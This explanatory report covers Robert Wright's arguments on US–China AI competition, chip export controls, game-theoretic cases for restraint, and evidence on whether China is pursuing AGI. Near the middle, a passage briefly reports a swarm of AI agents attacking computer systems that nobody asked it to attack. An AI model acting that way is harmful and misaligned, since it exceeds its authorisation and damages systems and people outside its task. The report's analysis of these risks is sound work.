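# Robert Wright on China's AI intentions and safety concerns

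## What Robert Wright says about China and AI

Robert Wright is an American journalist who has written about technology, evolution and foreign policy since the 1980s. His books include *The Moral Animal* (1994), on evolutionary psychology, *Nonzero*, *The Evolution of God* and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017). He founded the video-interview site Bloggingheads.tv and now publishes the NonZero Newsletter and hosts a podcast of the same name. The name comes from game theory. In a zero-sum game, such as chess, one player's gain is the other's loss. In a non-zero-sum game, both players can gain or both can lose, so even rivals may have reason to cooperate. Wright believes that the United States and China are playing a non-zero-sum game over artificial intelligence, and that Americans fail to see this because they misread China's aims.

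A few terms recur in the dispute. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, though definitions vary. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people. Some people expect it to follow soon after AGI, because an AI that can do AI research could improve itself. A China hawk believes that China is a grave rival and that the United States must outpace and restrict Chinese progress in AI. Wright uses "But China" as a label for the argument, which he opposes, that the United States cannot regulate or slow AI because China would then win.

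### From the 2023 essay to *The God Test*

In *The AI revolution calls for a foreign policy revolution* (June 2023), Wright argued that Washington should engage with China and draw it into an international effort to guide AI. He wanted a change in foreign policy as large as the one that followed George Kennan's 1947 article in *Foreign Affairs*, in which the American diplomat argued for "containing" the Soviet Union. In the Washington Post version, *To Blunt the Threat of Harm From AI, First Prevent Cold War II* (2023), Wright based his case on fairly ordinary harms, such as waves of unemployment and better tools for hackers. That autumn, in *Chances of averting apocalypse rise!* (2023), he described himself as agnostic about the more exotic prospect of a superintelligence that crushes humanity.

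Wright already differed from others who favoured cooperation over how far the two countries would have to reconcile. In August 2023 the political scientist Ian Bremmer and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed that Washington and Beijing find areas of agreement on AI while remaining rivals elsewhere. Wright praised them in NonZero Newsletter's *AI enlightenment is dawning* but thought them too timid. He argued that if the stakes were as high as they wrote, both governments, China's as much as America's, should give their quarrels lower priority.

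By November 2024, Wright was arguing mainly with the AI industry. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is an AI Arms Race Inevitable?*, he and host Nathan Labenz tried to explain why hawkish views had spread among people who worry about AI safety. Wright said many of them already expected AI to reach a threshold beyond which it would improve so fast that the first country across would dominate all others, a belief that would make anyone want their own country to get there first. He also suspected financial motives, since a company that invokes China may win subsidies. Labenz had heard that in a polarised Washington, almost nothing passes unless its backers present it as a way to get ahead of China, though he warned that this was hearsay.

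In *The God Test*, published on 23 June 2026, Wright presents AI as a threshold in the history of life on Earth. The "test" is whether humanity can cooperate well enough to get through it. Kaiser Kuo said in *"But China!"*, an episode of his podcast on Chinese affairs, that the supposed race with China is central to the book. Wright's language had hardened by then. Lichtenberg reported in *Robert Wright sees an 'earthquake' coming from AI* (2026) that Wright called the belief in an existential race with China, which he attributes to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, a "suicidal ideology". Wright also saw hope in a renewed US–China dialogue on AI safety and in the Trump administration's decision to review powerful models after all.

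### Why rivals misread each other

Wright thinks the main obstacle to cooperation lies in human psychology. His remedy is what he calls cognitive empathy, which means understanding how a situation looks to someone else without necessarily sharing their feelings or agreeing with them. He was under contract to write a book on that subject when he turned his attention to AI because of GPT-4.

Wright singles out attribution error among the biases that block cognitive empathy. The term originally meant explaining other people's behaviour by their character while neglecting their circumstances. Wright uses it in a fuller sense, in which people attribute a rival's bad behaviour to its nature and their own side's to the situation. For example, an American with this bias sees a Chinese military buildup as a sign that China is aggressive, but an American buildup as a response to a threat.

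Two countries that both reason this way can frighten each other without either intending it. One takes a step in self-defence, the other sees preparation for attack and responds, and the first takes the response as proof of a threat. Wright cites the lead-up to the First World War as an example. In The Cognitive Revolution's *The God We Deserve* (June 2026), he applied the pattern to Taiwan and to US export controls, which restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Americans describe both policies as defensive, but many Chinese, he said, believe that Washington simply wants to keep China down.

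Most of Wright's examples are American acts that alarm China. He gives fewer examples of Chinese acts that Americans misread. In the 2024 conversation he mentioned two. American sanctions push authoritarian states together, and these states then look to Americans like a single hostile bloc. China also presses Hollywood studios over maps that bear on its territorial claims, which Americans may take as an attempt to spread its system. Wright said there were other possible explanations for this pressure, but he did not say what they were.

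Wright does not think the bias is unique to Americans. In *Blinken's China damage control* (2023), he wrote that both countries had worked to ruin their relationship, and that the US had recently done more of the damage. His newsletter that August drew on Paul Heer, a former US national intelligence officer for East Asia, who thought each government was waiting for the other to admit its errors. Wright does not defend everything the Chinese government does. He calls its treatment of the Uighurs horrible and considers Xi Jinping closer to an autocrat than China's previous leaders were.

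Attribution error is a good reason to distrust a confident judgement about a rival, but it doesn't justify the opposite judgement, because a country that Americans view with bias may still be aggressive. Determining whether China is aggressive requires evidence about China.

### The pandemic comparison

Both countries must stand to gain from restraint for it to be worthwhile, and better understanding alone is not enough. Wright made this argument most sharply in April 2026, after Anthropic had built Mythos, a model with an unprecedented ability to find and exploit flaws in software. Jordan Schneider, who hosts the ChinaTalk podcast, dismissed the idea that the United States and China should deal with such systems through dialogue. He said that states will always want to hack each other, and that the problem was unlike a pandemic, which threatens everyone.

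In *The new Blob is even scarier than the old one* (2026), Wright replied that it was very like a pandemic, and described two ways both countries could lose. A non-state group could get hold of AI hackers that copy themselves across borders and destroy energy, financial or communications networks. Or one power could mistake a computer failure for the start of a cyberattack and strike back in fear.

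A small game shows how Schneider and Wright can each be partly right. The numbers are illustrative, not Wright's. Suppose each country either restrains its most dangerous AI work or races ahead. If only one country races, it gains 3 and the other loses 3. If both race or both hold back, neither gains an edge. The payoffs in every outcome add to zero, and racing is always the better choice. Espionage, which Schneider had in mind, is roughly like this.

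This version of the game adds a possible disaster that would lower each country's payoff by 10. Its assumed probability is zero if both hold back, 20 percent if one races and 40 percent if both race, so the expected loss to each country is 2 with one racer and 4 with two. The American payoff comes first in the table.

| | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 1 |
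| **United States races** | 1, −5 | −4, −4 |

Joint restraint now leaves both countries better off than a joint race, as Wright argues. But each country still does better by racing, whatever the other does: it gets 1 instead of 0 if the other holds back, and −4 instead of −5 if the other races. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither country can safely hold back alone, so a deal needs inspection and some penalty for cheating.

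The incentives change if the technology is more dangerous. If the probability of disaster rises to 40 percent with one racer and 60 percent with two, a country that races alone gets 3 − 4 = −1, which is worse than the 0 it would get from joint restraint. Neither country then has a motive to break a deal that it expects the other to keep, though each would still race if it expected the other to race, because −6 is better than −7. With these stakes, racing alone becomes worse than joint restraint when the probability of disaster from a single racer passes 30 percent, because the expected loss then exceeds the advantage of 3.

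The pandemic comparison therefore shows that dialogue has something to offer. Whether dialogue would be enough depends on how likely the disaster is and how much a lead is worth, and Wright estimates neither. In Rozenshtein and Wright's *"The God Test" AI as Cosmic Reckoning* (2026), an interview with the law professor Alan Rozenshtein, he said that an AI-made bioweapon or a self-replicating hacker was possible but less likely than the disruption of jobs. The two governments' own estimates of the risk and the value of a lead also matter, because the governments will act on them.

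Wright cites the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty as a precedent for restraint between enemies. Richard Nixon agreed to leave American missiles vulnerable as long as the Soviet Union verifiably did the same, because large missile defences could have tempted one side to strike. Wright concedes that restraint is harder to achieve with AI. Unlike the victim of a missile strike, the victim of a cyberattack may not know whom to punish, so deterrence is weaker.

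### Organic transparency

If AI dangers cross borders, good laws at home cannot keep a country safe. Each government needs to know that other countries are not developing certain systems. As early as 2023, Wright wrote that this would take fine-grained and intrusive monitoring, which a cold war would make very hard to arrange. Labenz illustrated the difficulty by saying that nobody can tell from outside a data centre what its computers are doing.

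Wright agrees that tense rivals can still strike particular bargains, but he doubts that a handful will be enough as the technology advances. Beyond formal inspection, he wants what he calls organic transparency, the knowledge of another country that comes from close and friendly contact. He told The Cognitive Revolution that when business people, scientists and performers from two countries mix freely, each side learns more about what is going on in the other. Americans in the Cold War did not worry about hidden hostile projects in Britain or France, partly because they had so much contact with both countries.

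That comparison doesn't show whether contact produced the trust or trust permitted the contact. Britain and France were also allies with elected governments. Trade and scientific exchange might give early warning of a large civilian project, but they would reveal little about a secret military one, so verification would still depend heavily on formal inspection.

To reach that kind of relationship, Wright wants the United States to stop trying to remake other governments and to give up sanctions over human rights, which he thinks almost never help the people they are meant for. In his most specific proposal, from 2024, China would promise not to invade Taiwan or stage confrontational military displays for the rest of the American president's term. In return, the president would stop sending weapons to Taiwan and try to prevent provocative visits by American politicians. The two leaders could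 then turn to the harder question of how to reassure each other about AI. Wright said he did not think China would refuse, though he cited no sign that it was interested.

Wright wants any resulting institutions to be as decentralised as possible. When Rozenshtein said the book in effect argues for world government, Wright answered that he prefers "global governance", because concentrated power is especially dangerous with AI and a worldwide tyranny would have no competitors.

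### What he knows about China's leaders

Wright's main claim about Chinese intentions is that he sees no good reason to think China wants to impose its form of government on the rest of the world. To support this, he said in 2024 that China does business with governments of every kind and wants them in its economic zone and voting its way in international bodies, but as a rule does not ask them to become authoritarian. He thinks Americans assume otherwise partly because they project onto China their own habit of exporting a system.

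Wright's certainty varies between conversations. In both conversations with Labenz, he said there was no evidence of such an aim. He took a position that is easier to defend when he spoke to Rozenshtein, in the same month as the second Labenz conversation. He said it was "very unclear" that China had this aim, and acknowledged that there was evidence others read as support.

He also appeals to China's military record. He suggested to Rozenshtein that an observer on Mars might notice that China has not invaded or bombed another country since 1979, while the United States has done so at least once per president. This comparison leaves out smaller uses of force, such as China's 1988 naval clash with Vietnam in the Spratly Islands and the deadly fighting with Indian troops in 2020. China was also much weaker than the United States for most of that period. The record is fair evidence against the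 view that China is bent on conquest, but it gives little indication of what China's leaders would do with a decisive lead in AI.

He says less about AI itself. In 2024 he remarked that China, because it is authoritarian, may have more interest than the United States in regulating AI and not moving too fast, given the disruption AI brings. He called this a parenthetical point. In the same conversation he said he suspected that China was only starting to take seriously the American idea of winning supremacy through an intelligence explosion. Both remarks are inferences about how such a government would think, and he cited no Chinese plan, speech or regulation to support them.

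Wright cites specialists mostly on American policy. He cited Paul Triolo, an expert on Chinese technology, for the argument that the chip controls weaken China's reasons not to attack Taiwan. He and Kuo discussed Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese AI, while talking about fear of Beijing and the effects of the chip controls. Wright also invites opponents onto his podcast. In *The US-China AI Race* (2026), he and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute discussed the case against global AI governance and how Mythos looks from China.

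Labenz provided the more direct evidence in the 2024 conversation. He brought up Chinese AI safety groups, the agreement between Xi and Joe Biden to keep AI out of nuclear launch decisions, and a rumour in AI circles that Xi might fear catastrophe from AI. In June 2026 Wright welcomed the AI talks Donald Trump had begun with China, but only as a first step, and he drew no conclusion from them about what China's leaders believe.

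### What reviewers made of the argument

Reviewers of *The God Test* said little about China but a good deal about cooperation in general. Bayesian Investor's *The God Test* (2026) came closest to addressing Wright's argument about China. Wright worries that Anthropic's hostility to China could lead it to train a model with false beliefs about Chinese behaviour. The reviewer doubted that, but thought the warning about tribal bias applied well to Anthropic's policy advice to government. He also wanted more detail on what policies to adopt.

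Others doubted that a common danger would bring nations together. The New Republic's reviewer argued that nuclear war has threatened everyone for over eighty years without making humanity wiser or more cooperative. That goes too far, given the arms control treaties Wright cites, but those treaties followed years of dangerous competition. George Scialabba (2026), writing in UnHerd, found the case for international governance obvious, but recalled that the cases for nuclear disarmament and cutting greenhouse gases had been just as obvious.

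The strongest objection is in Finite Ape's *The God Test*, by a longtime reader of Wright. The book presents the Cuban Missile Crisis, in which Kennedy and Khrushchev each worked out how the situation looked to the other, as a model of cognitive empathy. But nuclear weapons are of little use to a country with no enemy to deter, so two rivals can both give them up and lose nothing. AI earns money and does useful work every day, for companies as well as states. In the game above, a country would therefore gain something from racing even when its rival races too, and the danger would have to be correspondingly greater before restraint became the better choice.

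## What China hawks say, and how Wright replies

In Rozenshtein and Wright's *Scaling Laws* conversation (2026), Wright said that some people in Silicon Valley use "but China" as a convenient talking point against regulation. But he thinks Amodei sincerely believes that democracies and autocracies are in an existential race and that the United States must reach superintelligence first.

Some companies do have money at stake. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the data-analysis company Palantir won contracts worth up to $10 billion, and Scale AI received a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. But a company can profit from a true warning, so the hawks' arguments still need an answer.

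Amodei told CBS News that he has "a hawkish position on China" (Shultz, 2026, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*). In *Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (The Wall Street Journal, 2025), he and Matt Pottinger, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term, wrote that AI would probably be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027. They called for strong export controls.

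### The case for an American lead

Amodei mainly fears what the Chinese government could do with very powerful AI, whatever the government intends today. In a February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk, he compared such AI to a country of 10 million people in a data centre, each a Nobel Prize winner in any field. A state with that workforce could speed up its science and economy, analyse intelligence and control swarms of drones.

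Amodei returned to the point in his September 2026 essay on slowing AI development. In a passage that Bauschard (2026) quotes in *The Race to What?*, he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger for the United States and the world". Seth (2026), in *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, reported that Bessent had called this America's "biggest risk" on AI. Amodei argues that Chinese projects would run risks of losing control that American companies are trying to prevent, and that if the Chinese projects escaped those risks, they could dominate democracies militarily.

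This argument does not require China to be aggressive now, because a government's aims can change once it has the means. Wright therefore only partly answers it when he observes that China seldom asks other countries to copy its system. The weaker step is the claim that better AI would lead to military dominance. Bauschard points out that drones also need minerals, factories, engineers and supply chains. Jeffrey Ding, who studied how electricity changed the military balance of power, writes in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the change took decades and came mainly through communication, transport and logistics. He allows that AI could be different, especially if it speeds up its own development.

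Amodei also thinks a lead would make AI safer. If the two countries were evenly matched, each would have strong economic and military reasons to keep developing AI. He told ChinaTalk that opponents of AI legislation are "absolutely correct" to say that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He wants to widen the gap, so that a country two years ahead could spend six months of its lead on safety. Going faster would also widen the gap, but it would use up the time needed for care, so he prefers to hold China back with export controls.

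The actual gap is much smaller than two years. In April 2026, Wright put the estimated American lead at seven months. In his example, Amodei set aside a quarter of the lead for safety, which would be less than two months of a seven-month lead. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was hoping for an extra year or two to work on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend). Yet Bauschard reports that Amodei would let democracies slow down only by as much as their lead. With a seven-month lead, they could not gain a year unless China also slowed down or fell further behind.

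Amodei's plan aims at both. He wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, companies in democracies to agree on limits, and democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones. According to Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, he also asks Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. More hawkish critics also attacked him. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, thought even this much restraint would help Beijing.

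Agreements with Beijing are hard to enforce. Within the United States, one law can bind every AI company, so each knows its competitors must follow the same rules. Amodei told ChinaTalk that nothing similar binds the United States and China, which are in a "Hobbesian international anarchy" with no authority above them. He guessed that treaties might make things 10 percent safer, and he thought that was worth having. Schneider mentioned Xi's decision to care about climate change as a hopeful precedent, but added that solar panels bring no military advantage. Amodei replied that China had only partly kept its climate commitments.

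Wright allowed that truly convincing evidence that AI threatened civilisation might persuade both powers to hold back, and he told people who want a pause that finding such evidence should be their first task. In early 2025 he did not think it existed. In the 2026 essay he was much more alarmed, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked it to attack.

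Schneider expects states to keep hacking each other whatever agreements they sign. Two former Biden officials who discussed Mythos on his podcast were also pessimistic. Ben Buchanan, who had advised the White House on AI, doubted that international norms would prevent the use of AI to make bioweapons. Michael Sulmeyer, who had been responsible for cyber policy at the Pentagon, wondered whether it was already too late for norms. Both wanted the United States to keep its advantage. Wright complained that neither mentioned a treaty on AI cyberweapons.

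Wright quotes a *Financial Times* article by Chris McGuire, another former Biden official and now a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations. McGuire concluded from Mythos that American cyber security depends on the largest possible lead over China, and he advocated tighter restrictions on chips and chipmaking equipment. Fedasiuk, who debated Wright on whether a global pause is possible, focuses on how computing power shapes the global balance of power, according to the newsletter Faster, Please!

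Several of these arguments would hold even if China were not racing to AGI. McGuire's is about the hacking abilities of existing models, and Schneider's is about what spies ordinarily do. Computing power can also affect the balance of power without AGI. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined systems from seven leading Chinese developers and found that they could already contribute meaningfully to offensive cyber operations (CNAS 2026). It also warned that foreign users' dependence on these systems would give Beijing leverage even if nobody there sought it.

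Evidence about Chinese behaviour could more easily weaken Amodei's argument about slowing down, which assumes that Chinese companies would keep advancing while American ones waited. But Chinese companies could do that for profit, even if their government had no plan to build AGI.

### Do the chip controls work?

The Biden administration imposed the main export controls in October 2022. Transformer reports that they arose partly from the belief that the first country to reach AGI would gain irreversible dominance. The rules restricted chips that combined high computing power with fast data connections to other chips. Nvidia then sold China the H800, a chip with slower connections, until Washington tightened the rules in 2023. Amodei told ChinaTalk that there were ways to train a model despite the slower connections.

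He also said that the controls were never likely to keep a Chinese company from getting tens of thousands of chips. He estimated that DeepSeek, which he then considered China's most capable AI developer, had about 50,000 chips of various kinds, some of them probably smuggled. He expected the controls to prevent purchases of a million chips, which would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to hide.

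The best evidence that the controls work is about hardware. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment*, Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, reaches only 4 percent of Nvidia's total computing capacity in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Chhabra (2025) told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to chips and chipmaking tools is the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap.

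These figures come from a company that campaigns for the controls, and they compare two chipmakers rather than two countries. Chinese companies also use smuggled chips and rent American ones in foreign data centres. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* credits the democracies' large lead in computing power to innovation as well as to the controls. Chinese models remain close to the best American ones, some seven months behind. The controls have probably limited China's computing power, but we can't tell from the size of that gap how much longer or shorter it would have been without them. Beijing has also turned away some Nvidia chips that Washington was willing to sell, which further complicates the comparison.

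Wright objects to the harm that the controls may do even if they work. In the introduction to *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction*, a podcast with the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, he said he suspected that China finds the controls more threatening than American policymakers realise.

Wright cites no Chinese official for this, but there is some evidence of distrust in China's AI industry. *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) includes a translated post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, who trusted neither Anthropic nor OpenAI to make the best AI cheap and open to all, and especially did not want Anthropic to control it. Liu felt he had no choice but to join what he called a "cruel arms race", since other companies would build the same models without him. He was describing rivalry between companies, and one researcher's post is weak evidence of what China's leaders think.

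Wright's most developed objection is about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the world's most advanced AI chips. He explained it in his 2024 conversation with The Cognitive Revolution. Until a few years ago, TSMC's factories supplied both China and the West, so both had a reason to avoid a war that would almost certainly have shut the factories down. The United States might have bombed them if it were losing, or the Dutch company that supplies their most advanced machines could have stopped supporting them. Under export controls, China can no longer get those chips legally, so it has less to lose from a war.

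Wright meant that Chinese leaders, who already have other reasons to want Taiwan, would give less weight to losing the factories when considering an invasion. He was not predicting that China would attack just to destroy them. He acknowledged that sanctions, a weak economy and diplomatic consequences would still hold Chinese leaders back. Labenz added that Taiwan also makes many ordinary chips, and that the whole world economy would suffer without them. The controls therefore remove one deterrent among several, and Wright does not estimate how much it mattered. A hawk could reply that the controls also bring a military gain, since an army with fewer advanced chips may be less able to win a war over Taiwan.

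Wright also argues that the controls spur China to build its own chip industry, which would weaken American leverage and leave China with a supply of chips if a war destroyed Taiwan's. Schneider put a similar argument, which he attributed to Nvidia, to Amodei: Huawei gains customers when American companies sell fewer chips in China. Amodei accepted that China would probably catch up within 10 to 15 years but thought this almost irrelevant, because he expected the critical period for AI to come between 2026 and 2030. If powerful AI takes longer than he expected to arrive or to change the balance of power, the controls could end up strengthening China's chip industry.

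### The incentive to strike first

Wright also worries about what happens if the American lead grows. He takes this concern from *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. If two powers both believe that the first to reach superintelligence will dominate the other, the one behind has reason to sabotage its rival's AI projects through cyberattacks, or even launch a military attack, before it is too late. Wright told Rozenshtein that the belief need not be true for this to happen, so long as both countries hold it.

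Hendrycks and his co-authors think this danger could keep the peace, because a country that expects its rival to sabotage any bid for dominance has reason not to make one. They call the situation mutually assured AI malfunction, after mutually assured destruction, in which nuclear powers do not attack each other because the attacker would be destroyed in return.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the idea requires. Suppose the country behind would suffer 100 units of harm if its rival became dominant. Sabotage would have an even chance of preventing that, but would bring 20 units of harm, mostly through retaliation. Sabotage is then worthwhile if the country behind thinks its rival has more than a 40 percent chance of becoming dominant, because at 40 percent it would prevent an expected 20 units of harm (half of 40 percent of 100). A leading country that knew this threshold could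 stop short of it.

Wright doubts that the leader would know. He thinks the rules are fuzzier than in nuclear deterrence and that each side's actions are easier to misread. In the example, the United States might think that China puts the chance of American dominance at 20 percent when China actually puts it at 50. The United States would then carry on, thinking it was safe, and provoke the attack. Wright thinks Washington has historically been very bad at judging when rivals feel threatened. He notes that all three authors support the chip controls, and he thinks Americans underestimate how the controls affect China. The controls could also reduce what China would lose if an attack stopped Taiwan's factories. If the United States came close to AGI, disabling the factories could become a goal in itself.

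Others share the concern. Bauschard cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics, the research arm of *Foreign Policy* magazine, warned that China might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI projects if it believed American companies were nearing AGI.

The strength of the incentive depends on how sudden the final advance would be. Wright told Rozenshtein that Amodei "totally subscribes" to the idea that a lead of two or three months near the threshold would become an enormous one. Labenz, however, had taken Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* to mean that progress will speed up but not jump, because experiments and training runs take time. In that case, a country a few months behind would have less reason to panic.

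Labenz also relayed a point from the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who had asked why TSMC's factories were still standing if China's leaders believed what American AI companies believe about AGI. Mowshowitz answered that the leaders did not yet believe it in their gut. This would explain why the danger Wright describes has not materialised, and it also means the danger would grow if American warnings about AGI persuaded Beijing.

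Amodei fears a close race, in which neither country can be careful without risking falling behind, while Wright fears a wide and growing lead, which could push the country behind into an attack. Both could be right, and if so, no size of lead is safe without some agreement between the two countries.

### Whether China would agree

Rozenshtein gave the hawks' reply to Wright, saying that even the most extreme hawks would welcome cooperation with China if they could get it, just as the nuclear strategists of the early Cold War would have liked to be friends with the Soviet Union. But the hawks think cooperation is out of reach. Rozenshtein thinks the important question is whether institutions can make cooperation rational for both countries and protect each from cheating by the other.

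Wright replied that he prefers decentralised global governance, as described above, but acknowledged that this left doubts about China in particular. When Rozenshtein pressed him on how to achieve it, he agreed that Washington would need to reverse course completely. He called that "the magnitude of the challenge" and returned to the need for people to overcome their tribal biases. That explains why cooperation is difficult, but it does not answer Rozenshtein's objection about cheating.

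The hawks also have to explain what they would do with a lead. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei proposed that a coalition of democracies gain such a large advantage that its adversaries would do better to "give up competing with democracies" in return for a share of AI's benefits. Wright complained to Labenz that Amodei never explained what giving up would involve. Labenz wondered whether the Chinese government would survive the bargain. If its leaders thought it would not, they would have good reason to resist while they still could.

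By 2026 the two governments were at least talking. In May, Bessent said that China was interested in discussing guardrails because the United States was ahead (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). He offered no evidence for that motive, and a shared fear of misuse would explain the talks equally well. Amodei, who had been "relatively skeptical" of cooperation in 2025, now supports seeking it. In November 2026, he welcomed a new US–China hotline for reporting AI incidents and called for coordination on safety, while still insisting on the export controls (Amodei 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*).

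Those two aims may conflict. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will not accept an agreement to slow AI development that leaves it permanently in second place. He proposes that the United States use the threat of throttling to encourage a mutual deal, and give up throttling in exchange for an agreed pace of development. This approach keeps the hawks' pressure but uses it to reach an agreement, which can work only if Washington is willing to relax the threat when China complies.

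## Is China racing to build AGI?

Wright rarely says directly whether China is racing to build AGI. One exception was in 2024, when he suspected that China was only starting to take the American idea of such a race seriously.

People who say that China is racing may mean that it wants to lead the world in AI, that its companies want to build AGI, or that the state has made AGI a national goal and is spending accordingly. China wants to lead. In 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, set out to make the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and in April 2025 Xi urged the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, to "win the advantage" in AI. But a government can want to lead in factory robots and chatbots without trying to build AGI.

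### What Chinese companies want

In ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025, a believer in a Chinese AGI race argues with a sceptic. The believer's best evidence comes from company founders. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek said, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, whose company Moonshot makes the Kimi models, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, argued that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, AI that could do most human work would create the largest industry on Earth. Robin Li of Baidu disagreed, saying that nobody yet knew how to reach that level of intelligence.

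Founders have reasons to exaggerate. In *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, Qian notes that the head of Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) described his route to AGI just before the company sold shares to the public. But university and state-backed scientists describe similar routes, so she thinks these plans are more than marketing.

Leading American labs expect to reach AGI by automating programming and AI research, so that each model helps build a better one. Many Chinese researchers, however, think that human-level intelligence also requires contact with the physical world. Under this approach, a model learns to perceive through images and sound as well as text, and to predict the effects of its actions. A robot then carries out the actions, and the results become new training data. This loop would take much longer than one that runs entirely in software.

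Chinese labs are nevertheless automating software work too. In February 2026 MiniMax, which its Chinese peers consider purely commercial, announced that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute reported a system that feeds its own experience back into training and that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Neither used the American term "recursive self-improvement". *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that by November Chinese lab leaders were discussing the idea openly, and that Zhipu wanted its next model to be "fully self-training". jacquesthibs had the impression that Chinese companies now believed in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. If so, they lack the main reason Americans have for thinking that whoever gets there first wins everything.

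Companies can race without any order from the state. Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher, felt that rival companies had forced him into an arms race. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI run efficiently on chips. In a September 2026 post, he said he expected AI to match him at this within six months to a year. Zhang reports that the state-owned news outlet Yicai covered the post sympathetically, which suggests that officials did not object to it.

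Chinese companies are close enough to the frontier for their ambitions to matter. Zhou Li's (周力, 2026) survey of AI development and governance, *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 came fourth among 189 models that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compared. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Zhipu's GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software vulnerabilities.

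Alibaba and DeepSeek published their models' weights, so anyone with enough computers can run them, including American rivals. That would be a strange choice for a state seeking a decisive lead, but the companies have commercial reasons for it. Graylin explains in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Alibaba released open models to bring customers to its cloud service, and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers.

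### What the state has asked for

The Chinese phrase 通用人工智能 can mean AGI, but it can also mean general-purpose AI, which can do many kinds of tasks but not necessarily as well as people. Much of the argument over Chinese policy depends on which meaning officials intended.

*AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* (Johnson, 2025) traces a state effort to build AGI to the 2017 plan, which listed "general artificial intelligence" models and theory among its research subjects. Qian thinks readers could safely take the phrase to mean general-purpose AI at that time. The Politburo used it in 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, and an article in the party newspaper *People's Daily* then explained it by contrast with specialised AI. ChinaTalk's sceptic points out that when the industry ministry funded work under this heading, the projects included data centres with just 1,024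 advanced chips, and the same funding round covered the metaverse.

Johnson's other main evidence is the AI+ policy of August 2025, through which the State Council wants to spread AI across industry, science, consumer goods and government. The policy has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035, and VandeHei (2026), in *Inside China's mind on AI*, describes the 2030 goal as integrating AI across 90 percent of the economy. Johnson concludes that the State Council "effectively designated applied AGI as a national modernization benchmark". But the passages he quotes are about AI agents, smart devices, scientific models and new kinds of business, all of which a government could want without being interested in AGI.

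Johnson is more persuasive when he argues that Beijing does not have to choose between spreading AI and advancing it. Sales of ordinary AI products can pay for research, and better models make better products. The state has also explicitly supported AGI research. The Beijing city government and the science ministry backed the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, founded in 2020, and in 2023 the city promised to explore "new paths toward AGI". Hannas, Chang and Chou find in *Wuhan's AI Development* that China's top state-funded institutes are pursuing AGI through machines that learn from real surroundings.

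In September 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke argued the opposite in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, published in The Wire China. They found that most of China's influential policy advisers doubted that AGI was imminent and thought today's methods probably could not reach it. The country's top leaders had not made it a priority. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke saw no sign of a Chinese Manhattan Project and thought AI policy was mainly a way to move the economy beyond low-cost exports.

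Some prominent Chinese figures openly favor practical uses of AI over the pursuit of AGI. Gong Ke, who heads a state AI strategy institute, thinks bringing AI to everyone matters more to China than the grand story of AGI. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, holds a similar view. But believers in AGI also have access to the leadership. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks of AGI as machines that can act in and adapt to the physical and social world, briefed the Politburo at the April 2025 session where Xi spoke.

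Six months after The Wire China published that argument, the government named AGI in its new Five-Year Plan, the national programme for 2026 to 2030. The plan includes an instruction to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence" and separately promotes general-purpose models, so the phrase can hardly mean only general-purpose AI. This is better evidence for Johnson's conclusion than anything he had in 2025, but it falls well short of showing that China is racing to build AGI. The instruction sets no date, budget or measure of success, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning it is interested but not convinced that AGI will soon transform the world.

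### The chips China turned down

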